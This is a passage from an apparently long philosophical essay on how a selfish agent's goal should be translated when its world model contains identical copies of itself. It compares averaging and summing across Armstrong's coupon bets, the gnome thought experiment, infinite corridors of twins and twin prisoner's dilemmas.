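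The rule for valuing lotteries depends on the axiom of independence, under which an agent prefers A to B exactly when it prefers "A with probability p, otherwise C" to "B with probability p, otherwise C". The usual argument for the axiom is that only one possible world is actual, so what would happen in one world should not affect preferences about another.

Wei Dai doubts that this argument works when an agent is uncertain about where it is in a world. Both locations are then real, and what happens at one can affect what the agent wants at the other. In Dai's example, somebody copies you in your sleep, and you and the copy wake up in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives vaccine A to whoever presses it, and button B gives vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. You want at least one of you to have an effective vaccine and don't know which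 vaccine works, so you press C. But you can't assign a utility to "I receive vaccine A" alone, because its value depends on what the other person receives. You can assign utilities to outcomes that describe what both people receive, but then the probability that you are the original plays no part in the decision.

The example is consistent with linear translation. The goal "at least one of us has an effective vaccine" is already invariant, so averaging leaves it unchanged. A linear rule can return a goal that isn't a sum over locations if the goal it starts from isn't one either. Dai's argument does weaken the reason for linearity that treats one's location as the result of a lottery.

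John Harsanyi's aggregation theorem of 1955 arrives at a sum without that step. It uses only lotteries over whole outcomes, for which the usual case for independence still holds. Goodman and Lederman (2024), in *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*, give a version for a finite population whose levels of wellbeing are comparable. It has four assumptions:

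- Strong Pareto: an outcome is better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody.
- Anonymity: exchanging people's positions makes an outcome neither better nor worse.
- Ex Ante Indifference: two lotteries are equally good if they give each person the same expected wellbeing.
- The overall preference maximises the expected value of some utility function.

It follows that one lottery is at least as good as another exactly when the sum of people's expected wellbeing is at least as great. In the two-room case, let U be the overall utility function, with U(0, 0) = 0. A lottery that yields (n, 0) with probability 1/n, and otherwise (0, 0), gives B's occupant one expected coin and C's occupant none, just as a certain (1, 0) does. Hence U(n, 0) = n · U(1, 0), and by Anonymity U(0, n) = n · U(1, 0) too. A fair lottery between (2b, 0) and (0, 2c) gives the occupants b and c expected coins, just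 as (b, c) does. So U(b, c) = (b + c) · U(1, 0), and Strong Pareto makes U(1, 0) positive. When the number of twins is fixed, the sum ranks outcomes and lotteries exactly as the mean does.

The alternatives to the mean violate Ex Ante Indifference. For example, a fair lottery between (2, 0) and (0, 2) gives each occupant an expected one coin, the same as (1, 1) for certain. But the lottery scores higher under the maximum, by 2 to 1, and the certain outcome scores higher under the minimum, by 1 to 0. Goodman and Lederman acknowledge that the axiom is very strong and that it excludes caring about equality in the final outcome, as a well-known example by Diamond illustrates. Many people care about such equality when they judge a society. The axiom seems easier to accept for translating a selfish goal, because if the agent would be indifferent on either reading of "my tray", its old goal gives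 no basis for a preference.

The axiom applies to utilities, which need not equal the number of coins. If the old utility of n coins was √n, the averaged goal is (√b + √c)/2, which is about 0.87 for (3, 0) and 1.21 for (2, 1). This agent prefers an even division, but only because each extra coin was worth less to it than the last in the old model.

### A theory in which the best-off copy counts

In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel propose a formal theory of agents that comes close to the "at least one" rule. The agent's preferences concern which computations the universe runs. A selfish agent tries to minimize a loss function that refers to its own source code. "Me" therefore means any place where this program runs, so there is no need to choose among copies.

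Their definition collects every history of actions and observations on which the universe runs the program. Each history gets the loss of its worst possible continuation, and the agent's overall loss is the smallest of these. They write that "the best-off copy determines the loss". Suppose that in the outcome (3, 0) both occupants live out their full span, and that loss is minus the number of coins. The occupants' losses are −3 and 0, so the overall loss is −3, which corresponds to a utility of 3. In general, the theory takes the maximum, max(b, c). For a yes-or-no goal, such as "there is a coin in my tray", this is the "at least one" rule.

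It is weak evidence for either, since the authors call the definition "somewhat arbitrary". The firm part of the theory is the monotonicity principle that running more computations never makes things worse. In a discussion of the post, Kosoy says that a sum over programs would also be possible and that the minimum of the losses seemed less extreme. Under such a sum, two occupants with exactly the same history would count once, because they run the same computation.

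Monotonicity excludes the mean. If the universe runs one copy with three coins and then adds a copy with none, the mean drops from 3 to 1.5, while the maximum stays at 3. Monotonicity also implies that death is the worst outcome for a selfish agent, which the authors find odd because people can imagine worse. *Non-monotonic infra-Bayesian physicalism* reformulates the theory without monotonicity, which removes this objection to the mean.

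### Goals that averaging cancels

Some goals cancel out when averaged. Suppose the old model already had two rooms, with a visible difference between them, and the agent wanted more coins than the other occupant, so its utility was b − c. In the new model, the difference is an illusion and the occupants are identical. Swapping them turns b − c into c − b, and the mean of the two is 0 for every outcome. An agent with no other goal then has no reason to prefer one action over another.

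Averaging also reduces to zero every goal that some symmetry turns into its own negative. If u(gx) = −u(x), a linear rule that gives u and u(g·) the same result must satisfy A(u) = −A(u), so A(u) = 0. The ordinary selfish goal b is the sum of (b + c)/2, which the occupants have in common, and (b − c)/2, which sets them against each other. Averaging keeps the first part and deletes the second.

If the agent's goal is its own coins, b, minus k times its twin's coins, c, then averaging changes the goal from b − kc to (1 − k)(b + c)/2.

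| Old goal | Averaged goal | What the agent now wants |
|---|---|---|
| b + c | b + c | More coins in total, as before |
| b | (b + c)/2 | More coins in total |
| b − c/2 | (b + c)/4 | More coins in total |
| b − c | 0 | Nothing |
| b − 2c | −(b + c)/2 | Fewer coins in total |

A mildly competitive agent thus ends up with the same preferences as a selfish one, and a spiteful agent ends up wanting both trays empty. If the agent instead only wants to win, with utility 1 when b is greater than c and 0 otherwise, the averaged goal is 1/2 whenever the trays differ and 0 when they are equal. The agent then wants somebody to win and doesn't care who. If the old goal had counted a tie as half a win, the average would be 1/2 everywhere, and the agent would again be indifferent to everything.

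Taking the larger of b − c and c − b avoids the constant, but it gives |b − c|, the swap-test goal that ignores who wins. No invariant function of the two trays can express a wish to beat one's twin. The linear rule at least makes the failure obvious, because the averaged goal is a constant.

### Infinitely many twins

When there are infinitely many symmetries, we can't divide by |G|, but for some groups we can replace the sum with an integral. This works for *compact* groups, which are, roughly, those that don't extend to infinity, such as the rotations of a circle. A compact group has exactly one measure of total weight 1 that treats all its symmetries equally, called the Haar measure, and the averaged goal is the integral of u(gx) over g with respect to this measure. *Dimensionless machine learning* notes that, for suitably well-behaved goals, this average is still the only linear rule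 that treats u and u(g·) alike and preserves invariant goals.

A harder case is an endless corridor of identical rooms, numbered …, −1, 0, 1, …, with a draught that distinguishes left from right. The symmetries are the shifts by any whole number of rooms, and all the occupants are twins. If each room had the same weight w, then n rooms would have total weight nw, which exceeds 1 for large enough n unless w is 0.

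Mathematicians replace the ordinary average with an *invariant mean*. This is a linear rule that assigns a number to each bounded allocation of coins. It assigns n when every room has n coins, never assigns a negative number to an allocation without negative entries, and assigns the same number when an allocation is shifted. Such means exist, but there are far too many of them. *Topological Invariant Means on Locally Compact Groups* (2021) proves that bounded sequences have 2ᶜ invariant means, where c is the number of real numbers. *Near actions* (2019) reports Chou's theorem that every infinite group with an invariant mean has at least 2ᶜ of them.

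The means give different values even in simple cases. Suppose each room from 0 rightwards contains one coin and the other rooms are empty. The rooms with coins form a *thick* set, meaning that it contains a shifted copy of every finite set of rooms. *Generalized Limits of Finitely Additive Measures on Locally Compact Groups* (2026) cites a theorem that every thick set has the value 1 under some invariant mean. The empty rooms also form a thick set, so another invariant mean gives them the value 1 and the coins the value 0. Averaging over longer and longer stretches of corridor centred on room 0 gives 1/2. The symmetry of the model provides no reason to prefer any of these answers.

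Every invariant mean gives each room weight 0, so gains in finitely many rooms, such as a coin in each of a million trays, add nothing to the averaged goal. Pruss, in *Strict Dominance and Symmetry*, gives an example in which everybody gains and the average doesn't change. Let the occupant of room n gain 1/(1 + |n|). For any positive threshold, only finitely many rooms gain more than it, and those rooms have total weight 0, so the mean gain must be 0.

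Invariance can conflict with everybody's interests even without averaging. Suppose the occupant of room n has utility n/(1 + |n|), so that each occupant has less than their right-hand neighbour. If everyone then receives their right-hand neighbour's utility, every occupant is better off. But the new allocation is a shift of the old one, so an invariant goal must rate them equally. Pruss proves, using the axiom of choice, that invariance is compatible with always preferring what is better for everyone exactly when each symmetry returns some agent to its original place after finitely many repetitions. This condition holds for every finite model but not for the corridor, because repeating a shift never returns anyone to their original room.

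Goodman and Lederman study a weaker form of impartiality, Permutation Invariance, which requires only that the ranking of two outcomes stay the same when the people in both are rearranged in the same way. They credit Amanda Askell with the result that no complete ranking satisfies both Strong Pareto and even this weaker condition. To adapt the proof to infinitely many interchangeable rooms, let w put a coin in every even room, let w⁻ do the same except that room 0 stays empty, and let v put a coin in every odd room. Exchanging the even and odd rooms swaps w and v, so neither can be better than the other. Suppose they are equally good. By Strong Pareto, w is better than w⁻, so v is also better than w⁻. But another rearrangement swaps v and w⁻, so v cannot be better than w⁻. Therefore w and v are not comparable. A utility function makes any two outcomes comparable, so no utility function satisfies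 both conditions.

Askell (2018), in *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics*, argues that incomparability of this kind extends to most pairs of infinite worlds.

The Sum Order, a ranking that Lauwers and Vallentyne studied in 2004, leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked. It subtracts one outcome from the other, room by room, and ranks the two only if the differences add up to the same total, finite or infinite, in every order. It ranks w above w⁻ by one coin, so finite gains affect the ranking again, but it leaves w and v unranked. Goodman and Lederman prove that, when utilities are whole numbers, no ranking that satisfies their axioms compares more pairs.

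Askell argues that the universe may well contain infinitely many people, since leading cosmological theories allow or predict it. But an agent has an infinite orbit only if symmetries of its world model carry it onto infinitely many others. A single landmark in the corridor, such as a lamp outside room 0, rules out every shift.

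## Choosing between the average and the sum

With a fixed number of twins, the sum is the mean multiplied by a constant, so the two rank every lottery the same way. The constant matters only if the agent also has another goal. In the two-room model, the sum then gives the coins twice as much weight relative to that goal as the mean does.

The two rules can lead to different choices when some outcomes contain more twins than others. Suppose that room C can be empty. If the occupant of B is alone with three coins, the sum and the average are both 3. Adding an occupant with one coin in C raises the sum to 4 and lowers the average to 2, so an agent that could fill room C would do so under the sum rule but not under the average rule.

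### A coupon that pays on tails

Most of the argument about the two rules concerns a bet from Stuart Armstrong's *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2011). A machine creates one agent if a fair coin lands heads and two if it lands tails. The rooms they are in are identical, and no agent learns how the coin landed or whether anyone else exists. Each can pay £x for a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails, and utility is proportional to money. The *break-even price* is the highest price at which an agent with a given goal would buy.

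The agents are identical and follow the same procedure, so they make *linked decisions*, meaning either every agent buys or none does. Refusing is worth 0, while the value of buying depends on the rule.

| Rule | Heads (one agent) | Tails (two agents) | Expected value of buying | Break-even price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | −x | 2(1 − x) | 1 − 3x/2 | 2/3 |
| Average | −x | 1 − x | 1/2 − x | 1/2 |

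The coupon loses once on heads and wins twice on tails. The sum counts both wins, while the average counts them as one.

The two prices match rival views on what probability an agent in one of these rooms should assign to tails. Under the self-sampling assumption, agents reason as if they were drawn at random from the observers who actually exist, which gives 1/2. Under the self-indication assumption, they reason as if they were drawn at random from all possible observers, which gives 2/3. Armstrong takes no side. He uses only the coin's own odds, so his agents pay different prices because they value different things.

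In these problems, a change in probabilities can be offset by a change in values, leaving the agent's choices the same. Another of Armstrong's texts from 2011, *Revisiting the anthropic trilemma III*, describes three ways to reach the same choices about copies. One uses the self-indication assumption and has each agent count only the effect of its own act. Another uses self-sampling and scales utility by the number of copies. The third uses the objective odds and credits a decision with its effect on every copy that makes it. No experiment could distinguish them. Whether to add or average is therefore a definite question only once the probabilities are settled. From here on, they are the coin's odds unless stated otherwise.

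Armstrong's anthropic decision theory extends this method to agents who are not identical. He defines a linking as a restriction on the decisions two agents can jointly reach, and calls it self-confirming if both agents believing it makes it true. Identical agents who believe they will choose alike do so, but they are wrong if they believe they will choose differently. An agent that follows the theory accepts self-confirming linkings with any agent that would do the same, then maximises expected utility with the ordinary odds. The theory takes the utility function as given, so it can't determine whether to use the sum or the average.

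### Worlds without the agent

The old goal, "coins in my tray", doesn't specify a value for worlds in which the agent doesn't exist, because the one-room model has no such worlds, but the coupon case does. Armstrong calls the two possible agents, who are otherwise identical, Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. Heads creates just one of them, with equal chance, so each has a probability of 1/4 of being alone, and the probability that both exist is 1/2. The 2017 version of his paper distinguishes two kinds of selfishness. A *physically selfish* Sleeping Beauty values only Sleeping Beauty. A *psychologically selfish* one does the same if both agents exist, but if only one exists, she values that one, whichever it is.

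The table gives Armstrong's values for buying, from Sleeping Beauty's side.

| Goal | Heads, Sleeping Beauty alone | Heads, Snow White alone | Tails, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | −x | −x | 2(1 − x) |
| Average | −x | −x | 1 − x |
| Physically selfish | −x | 0 | 1 − x |
| Psychologically selfish | −x | −x | 1 − x |

The psychologically selfish agent has the same payoffs as the average utilitarian, so she pays up to 1/2. The physically selfish agent expects (1/4)(−x) + (1/2)(1 − x) = 1/2 − 3x/4 from buying at price x. Armstrong notes that this is half of what a total utilitarian expects, so the physically selfish agent, like the total utilitarian, pays up to 2/3.

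Orbit averaging makes the values match in every world, not just in expectation. Swapping the two names also swaps the two heads worlds. For the physically selfish goal, the mean of −x and 0 is −x/2 in each heads world, and the mean on tails is 1 − x, so each value is half the corresponding value in the total row. For the psychologically selfish goal, the result is −x, −x and 1 − x, which is the average row.

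The same holds when the agents have different amounts of money. Let b be Sleeping Beauty's money and c Snow White's, with zero for anyone who doesn't exist. The physically selfish goal is b, and orbit averaging turns it into (b + c)/2 in every world. The 2 is the number of possible agents in the orbit, so it doesn't change when only one of them exists, and the result is always a multiple of the sum. The psychologically selfish goal is b when both agents exist, and the existing agent's money when only one does. Averaging that goal gives (b + c)/2 when there are two agents and the one agent's full amount when there is one, which is the average over actual agents.

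Once the selfish goal covers worlds without the agent, the choice between the average and the sum is settled. There are also intermediate cases, such as one where Sleeping Beauty gives weight w to Snow White's money when Snow White exists in her place. Buying at price x is then worth (1/4)(−x) + (1/4)(−wx) + (1/2)(1 − x). The break-even price is 2/(3 + w), which is 2/3 for w = 0, 4/7 for w = 1/2, and 1/2 for w = 1.

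A physically selfish goal could also assign a fixed value k, other than zero, to a world without the agent. This doesn't affect the price of a coupon, because buying doesn't change who exists, but it matters for an agent that can create a twin. If one agent exists and has n coins, the averaged goal is (n + k)/2. Adding a twin with m coins makes it (n + m)/2, which is higher exactly when m is greater than k. In population ethics, this is a critical-level view, under which a new person makes things better only if that person's welfare is above a set level. With the psychologically selfish goal, the averaged value goes from n to (n + m)/2, so a twin is worth creating only if it will have more coins than the existing agent.

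De Blanc's method suggests that the one-room goal implies the psychological kind of selfishness. With his map φ, the translated utility is always a weighted mean of old utilities. A new state whose only occupant has n coins predicts the same pictures as the old state with n coins, so it should get utility n. To get half the sum, φ would have to send this new state to "n coins" only half the time and otherwise to some state worth 0, which nothing in the predicted observations supports. But this argument depends on the old model having no state for the agent's absence. If the agent had already considered its own absence and given it a value, φ could match that old state with the worlds that lack the agent, and could produce half the sum.

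### Armstrong's argument for adding

The dispute began before Armstrong had drawn this distinction. In February 2011, *Revisiting the anthropic trilemma I* described how his own intuitions about copying and merging led to a reversal of preferences that somebody could exploit for money. The next post, Armstrong's *Revisiting the anthropic trilemma II*, replaced the intuitions with four assumptions:

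1. The number of copies has no value in itself.
2. There are no preference reversals: the agent would pay nothing now to change a future copy's decision, and a copy would pay nothing to change the agent's.
3. In purely personal matters, such as whether to take a chocolate bar now or later, every copy decides as the agent does.
4. No copy has a special status in itself.

He divides the agent's utility into a personal part, about chocolate, and an impersonal part, about the state of the world. By the third assumption, a copy's utility function must include a term for its own chocolate, so the copy will sometimes sacrifice a little of the impersonal part to get chocolate. The second assumption requires the original agent to approve of this, so the original must care about the copy's chocolate too. If the copies did not all share the same goal, somebody could offer one of them a gain at another's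 expense and keep shrinking the gain. The copy would still accept after the deal had become bad for the original, who cares about both copies. Only a single utility function shared by all the copies prevents this.

The remaining question is how to weight each copy's personal utility. In one example, an agent is alone now, n copies will appear in ten minutes, and they will disappear ten minutes later. The agent can have a chocolate now or a slightly different one in ten or twenty minutes. Armstrong reads the third assumption as requiring it to choose as it would without any copies. This is possible only if its own chocolate has the same weight however many copies exist. Since no copy is special, each has that weight, and the personal utilities are summed. Armstrong found averaging more intuitive, but it is inconsistent with his assumptions.

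A commenter tested both rules on a numerical example. The agent can have one bar now, two bars in ten minutes or three in twenty, and ten copies will exist only in the middle period. In one version the copies get nothing, and in the other each also gets two bars if the agent chooses to wait ten minutes.

| Option | Average, copies get nothing | Sum, copies get nothing | Average, copies get two bars each | Sum, copies get two bars each |
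|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bar now | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two bars in ten minutes | 0.18 | 2 | 2 | 22 |
| Three bars in twenty minutes | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

In the first version, averaging reduces the value of two bars to 2/11, or 0.18, so the agent would rather have one bar now. That seems absurd, and the sum avoids it. But in the second version, the sum favours the middle option by 22 to 3, although an agent without copies would wait for three bars. The commenter found this absurd too, and would rather eat two chocolate bars than eat one and have a million brief copies eat one each before merging back. Armstrong's explanation of his first assumption doesn't help here, because he meant only that no particular number of copies, such as four or 77, is good or bad in itself. He also allowed that many happy copies could be better than few.

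The commenter also suggested dividing by the number of copies that will ever exist. In the example this number is always eleven, so a bar keeps the same weight at every moment and the agent makes the same choices as it would under the sum. This average therefore passes Armstrong's test with the delayed treats. It differs from the sum only when the agent can affect how many copies there will be or has to bet on the number. So Armstrong's derivation rules out dividing by the number of copies alive at the moment, but not the average in the coupon case, which divides by everyone the machine creates.

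### The gnomes

By November 2011, in *Anthropic Decision Theory IV*, Armstrong had instead concluded that selfish agents should pay 1/2. Each agent that buys at price x gets −x on heads and 1 − x on tails, whatever the others do. An average utilitarian assigns the same two values to buying. Armstrong proposed as an axiom that agents should decide alike in two situations with the same set-up, the same possible linked decisions and the same utilities for each decision. Selfish agents should therefore pay the same price as average utilitarians.

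A commenter called Manfred objected that a second coin toss could spread the agents over separate worlds. Of four equally likely worlds, one has a single agent and the first coin landing heads, two have a single agent and the first coin landing tails, and one is empty. An agent still gets −x or 1 − x, but an average utilitarian now pays 2/3. Armstrong replied that the "same set-up" means the same worlds with the same number of people in each. This answers the example but doesn't address what a selfish agent wants in worlds where it doesn't exist, which the axiom leaves out of the comparison.

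Beluga's 2014 post, *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents*, addressed this with a thought experiment in which each cell contains a gnome before the coin toss, and each gnome adopts the goal of any human who appears in its cell. A human is twice as likely to appear in a given cell on tails as on heads. A gnome that sees a human should therefore assign tails a probability of 2/3, by ordinary Bayesian updating, and advise a selfish human to pay up to 2/3. Beluga saw no reason for the human to ignore this advice.

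The same reasoning fails for utilitarians. If the gnome of a total utilitarian assigns tails a probability of 2/3, it computes (1/3)(−x) + (2/3) · 2(1 − x) and recommends paying up to 4/5. With the same probability, the gnome of an average utilitarian recommends paying up to 2/3. Both prices are higher than the earlier ones.

In the comments, lackofcheese traced the error to the gnome in the empty cell. A gnome that adopts a goal only when it sees a human is indifferent to worlds where its own cell stays empty. A total utilitarian isn't, because money lost in the other cell still counts. The price of 4/5 is right for somebody who wants the total "only if I exist", one of the goals that failed the swap test:

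(1/4) · 0 + (1/4)(−x) + (1/2) · 2(1 − x) = 1 − 5x/4

Likewise, 2/3 is right for the average "only if I exist". For the plain total and the plain average, the calculation must include the loss in the world where the gnome's cell is empty, and the prices return to 2/3 and 1/2. The selfish price stays at 2/3, since a selfish human and the gnome are both indifferent to that world. (Averaging "the total, only if I exist" over the swap gives the total multiplied by the number of agents who exist, divided by two. So a goal of this kind leads to neither the sum nor the average.)

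On this account, a human should follow a gnome's advice only if their utilities agree in every possible world, including those where the human was never created. Armstrong replied with gnomes that each adopt the goal of the nearest human. A gnome in an empty cell then cares about the person next door and advises selfish humans to pay 1/2. If that gnome instead hates the person next door, it recommends paying any price below 1. The formula 2/(3 + w) gives the same prices, 1/2 for w = 1 and 1 for w = −1.

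Armstrong took this as a sign that Beluga's result was an artefact of the gnomes. lackofcheese answered that selfish humans are indifferent to worlds without them, so they shouldn't listen to gnomes who do care about those worlds. The exchange shows that gnomes can't settle what a selfish person wants for a world without that person, because that preference has to be built into the gnome's goal from the start. Beluga, arguing for the other side, imagined an egoist who feels no closer to the person who might have been in cell B after a different toss than to the person now in cell C, and this egoist pays 1/2.

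### Jack and Roger

At the end of October 2014, Armstrong restated the argument without gnomes. If each of the two possible agents, Jack and Roger, is indifferent to worlds without him, he pays 2/3. But the original agents were strictly identical, and their names were only labels. An agent could therefore value being alone in the heads world the same as having an exact copy alone there instead, in which case he pays 1/2. In support, Armstrong asked whether anyone would treat a friend differently on hearing that the friend was a perfect copy and the original had never existed.

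Armstrong concluded that both agents are selfish and that neither is mistaken. The ordinary definition of selfishness is partial. It covers only worlds where an agent has a single line of future selves, and the two kinds of agent agree about all of those. They differ in how they extend the definition to worlds with copies. Armstrong connected the two extensions to theories of personal identity. An agent that values whoever most resembles it would happily enter a teleporter that scans it, builds a copy elsewhere and destroys the original, while an agent of the other kind might refuse. In his 2017 paper, he added that selfishness is not a stable concept, since agents that can change their definition of it will have a motive to do so.

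lackofcheese accepted that the word needs a utility function over all possible worlds to give it a meaning, but objected to one way of arriving at 1/2. Suppose that an agent doesn't know its name and averages over the people it might be. It pays 1/2. Yet it knows that it is either Jack or Roger, and that on learning which, it would pay 2/3, because it would then stop caring about the world that contains only the other one. Both possible answers lead to the same higher price, so why wait for the answer?

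Armstrong said that linked decisions remove the puzzle, and proposed a matching puzzle for agents that add, replacing the ticket with a film that both copies would enjoy. Before learning its name, an agent that adds counts the enjoyment twice. lackofcheese still thought that linked decisions did not help the agent that averages, because a commitment that harms one possible self normally benefits another. Here, an agent that refuses a ticket at 55 cents loses by its own standards whether it is Jack or Roger.

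This objection works against an agent whose goal changes when it learns its name, but not against Armstrong's psychologically selfish agent. If Jack values whoever exists in the heads world, hearing "you are Jack" gives him no reason to stop valuing Roger there, so his price stays at 1/2. lackofcheese conceded that valuing one's closest counterpart was a fair reason for paying 1/2. For a translated goal, this means that the invariant function has to be fixed over all worlds at once. If the average is instead retaken over whoever the agent might still be, the result depends on when that is done.

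### Who belongs in the average

An average also depends on people the decision doesn't affect. Armstrong adds Ω outsiders whom the agent cares about but who receive no coupon. If the created agents buy at price x, average wealth rises by 2(1 − x)/(2 + Ω) on tails and falls by x/(1 + Ω) on heads. Setting these equal gives a break-even price of 2(1 + Ω)/(4 + 3Ω).

| Outsiders | Break-even price |
|---|---|
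| 0 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.571 |
| 10 | 0.647 |
| 100 | 0.664 |

In a large population, the average gives a price for the coupon close to 2/3, the price under the sum, because one agent more or less barely changes the population's size. An agent that averages only over its copies avoids this, but it has to know exactly who is a copy. If it discovers Ω more copies on a distant planet, its price changes even though the coin toss doesn't affect them. Under the sum, the price is 2/3 whether or not they exist.

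Wei Dai found a more damaging case in the comments on Armstrong's post. Somebody tosses a coin, then tells 99 of 100 people off the street the true result and tells the other person the opposite. It seems that a selfish person who hears "heads" should pay up to 99 cents for a ticket worth $1 on heads. But if this person averages only over those who could be "me", meaning everybody who heard "heads", they will pay at most 50 cents. At a ticket price of x, the 99 people who heard "heads" gain 1 − x on average if the coin landed heads, and the one misinformed person loses x if it landed tails. These outcomes get equal weight, so the person bets as if they had no evidence, even though what they heard is right 99 times in 100. Dai added that in an infinite universe, where every observation occurs somewhere, an agent of this kind would never learn anything from evidence.

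Averaging over all hundred people gives the sensible price. At price x, the average gain on heads is 99(1 − x)/100 and the average loss on tails is x/100, so the break-even price is 0.99. If the hundred are twins, orbit averaging gives the same price, because it divides by the size of the whole orbit rather than by the number of people who heard something. This is a good reason to compute the group goal from the symmetries of the complete model, before any evidence arrives.

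The most extreme consequence appears in Tarsney's *Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism*. Average utilitarianism is the view that a world's value is the average lifetime welfare of everyone in it. Tarsney imagines an average utilitarian called Ava, who gives a probability of one in a billion to solipsism, the hypothesis that she is the only subject. She believes that if solipsism is false, there are 10¹⁸ subjects, which is a low estimate even if one counts only mammals that have lived since the dinosaurs went extinct. Ava can take one unit of welfare for herself or give a thousand units each to a thousand others.

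If others exist, the gift raises average welfare by 10⁶/10¹⁸ = 10⁻¹². If Ava is alone, keeping the unit raises it by 1, which is worth 10⁻⁹ in expectation after multiplying by the probability of solipsism. Keeping the unit therefore has a thousand times the expected value of the gift, although Ava is almost certain that the gift would do a million times more good. With these numbers, she should give her own interests a billion times the weight of anyone else's.

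Ignoring tiny probabilities would not solve the problem, because it arises with larger ones too. In Tarsney's second example, an average utilitarian is 99% confident that the universe will eventually contain at least 10⁵⁰ subjects and 1% confident that the total will be 10²⁰. She should base her choices almost entirely on the 1% possibility. One could instead rank options by expected total welfare divided by expected population, but this rule sometimes ranks one option above another even though its average is lower in every outcome.

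An agent that has just changed its world model is in a similar position to Ava. It may still give some credence to its old model, which has one room and no other agents. Suppose that credence is one in a million and the new model contains a billion twins. A machine picks one occupant, who can either take one coin or have the machine give 100 coins to someone else. In the old model, there is nobody else to receive them. Under the average, giving is worth about 100/10⁹ = 10⁻⁷. Taking is worth about 10⁻⁶, nearly all of it from the old model, so the agent takes the coin, as if it had never learned about the other rooms. Under the sum, giving is worth about 100 and taking about 1, so the agent gives the coins away.

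Linked decisions can remove the effect. If every occupant of the new model gets the same choice, and the gifts go to other occupants, then giving raises the average by 100 and taking raises it by 1, so the old model's one-in-a-million chance no longer matters. Averaging goes wrong as it did in Ava's case when an act affects only a few of the twins, but not when they all act and benefit together.

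The sum has the opposite tendency and favours worlds with many twins. If tails creates n agents instead of two, buying is worth −x/2 + n(1 − x)/2, and the break-even price is n/(n + 1). For a million agents, this is 0.999999, even though the coin is fair. With the average, the break-even price stays at 1/2. Beluga recognised this as a version of Nick Bostrom's "presumptuous philosopher", who is nearly certain that the universe is enormous without having checked, but did not think it a strong objection. In any case, the extreme odds don't come from the translation. A physically selfish agent with its original goal also breaks even at n/(n + 1) if heads creates one of the n possible agents at random, because it then has only one chance in n of existing to lose the money.

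## Finding out when the group goal changes what the agent does

An agent that replaces "coins in my tray" with the group goal (b + c)/2 may keep making the same choices. If it considers every outcome as likely as its mirror image, for example (3, 0) as likely as (0, 3), both goals have the same expected value.

### When the two goals agree

To prove this for any finite group of symmetries, let P(x) be the probability of outcome x, and suppose that P(gx) = P(x) for every symmetry g. The goal that first applies g and then u has the expected value

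Σ P(x) · u(gx) = Σ P(g⁻¹y) · u(y) = Σ P(y) · u(y)

The first step substitutes y for gx, and the second uses the symmetry of P. Every version of the goal therefore has the same expected value as u, and so does their mean, Ru.

In the two-room model, suppose (3, 0) and (0, 3) each have probability 0.4 and (1, 1) has probability 0.2. The selfish occupant of B expects 0.4 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.4 coins. The group goal's expected value is 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 1, which is also 1.4.

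Statisticians rely on the same fact when they train an image classifier on rotated copies of images. *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* (Chen, Dobriban and Lee, 2019) proves that averaging also reduces variance, which is the benefit statisticians want. In the example, b varies between 3 and 0 while the group goal stays at 1.5, but an agent that maximises expected utility ignores this difference.

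According to a corollary in *Representation Learning for Equivariant Inference with Guarantees* (2025), the expected value of a function depends only on its invariant part. The selfish goal b has two parts, and the competitive one, (b − c)/2, has an expected value of zero when the probabilities are symmetric, so removing it by averaging doesn't change the goal's expected value. Armstrong makes a similar split in a footnote, treating a psychologically selfish agent as an even mixture of a total utilitarian and an agent whose copies have opposed interests.

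The agent's choices affect the probabilities, so we also need to know which choices keep them symmetric. Suppose both rooms have the same starting conditions and available options, and both occupants follow the same rule for choosing what to do based on what they have observed. Exchanging the rooms then leaves the whole process unchanged, so P is symmetric. This holds for every rule the occupants could share, so the selfish goal and the group goal rank all these rules in the same order. Armstrong writes that identical agents with identical strategies cannot gain "in expectation" at each other's expense.

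This holds even if the occupants act differently. Their rule might be "press the button with probability 1/3" or "if your tray is the fuller one, pass a coin to the other room". Either rule can lead to unequal trays, but is equally likely to favour B or C. If the process is deterministic and the rooms start out alike, the trays always hold the same number of coins. The two utilities are then equal in the actual history as well as in expectation, because b = c implies (b + c)/2 = b.

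### A prisoner's dilemma between twins

Suppose each occupant has to choose between cooperating and defecting. If both cooperate, each gets 3 coins, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

| B's choice | C's choice | Outcome (b, c) | Selfish goal of B | Group goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | (3, 3) | 3 | 3 |
| Cooperate | Defect | (0, 5) | 0 | 2.5 |
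| Defect | Cooperate | (5, 0) | 5 | 2.5 |
| Defect | Defect | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |

With linked decisions, only the top and bottom rows are possible. Cooperation is then worth 3 and defection 1 under either goal, so both goals favour cooperation. Soares and Fallenstein make this argument in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) about agents that follow updateless decision theory. Such an agent chooses a whole policy in advance and treats its choice as determining what every instance of its algorithm does. Two of these agents cooperate "out of a selfish desire to achieve the higher symmetric payoff". Seeing twins cooperate therefore doesn't show that they care about each other.

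Under causal decision theory, the most common theory among philosophers, an agent considers only the effects of its own act. Its act doesn't affect the other occupant's choice, so it treats that choice as fixed. A selfish agent then defects, because defecting gets it 5 rather than 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the other defects. An agent with the group goal cooperates, because cooperating gives an average of 3 rather than 2.5 if the other cooperates, and 2.5 rather than 1 if the other defects. So in this game, the translation changes the behaviour of an agent that reasons causally, but not of one that links its decision to its twin's.

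The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz recommends changing values instead of decision theories. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he describes a prisoner called Twinky and her clone. If both stay silent, they each serve one year, and if both confess, they each serve five. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. Schwarz says that if Twinky cares about her clone's sentence as much as her own, silence becomes dominant. With his numbers, it is only weakly dominant. Twinky's silence reduces the average sentence from five years to one if the clone stays silent, but if the clone confesses, the average is five years whatever Twinky does.

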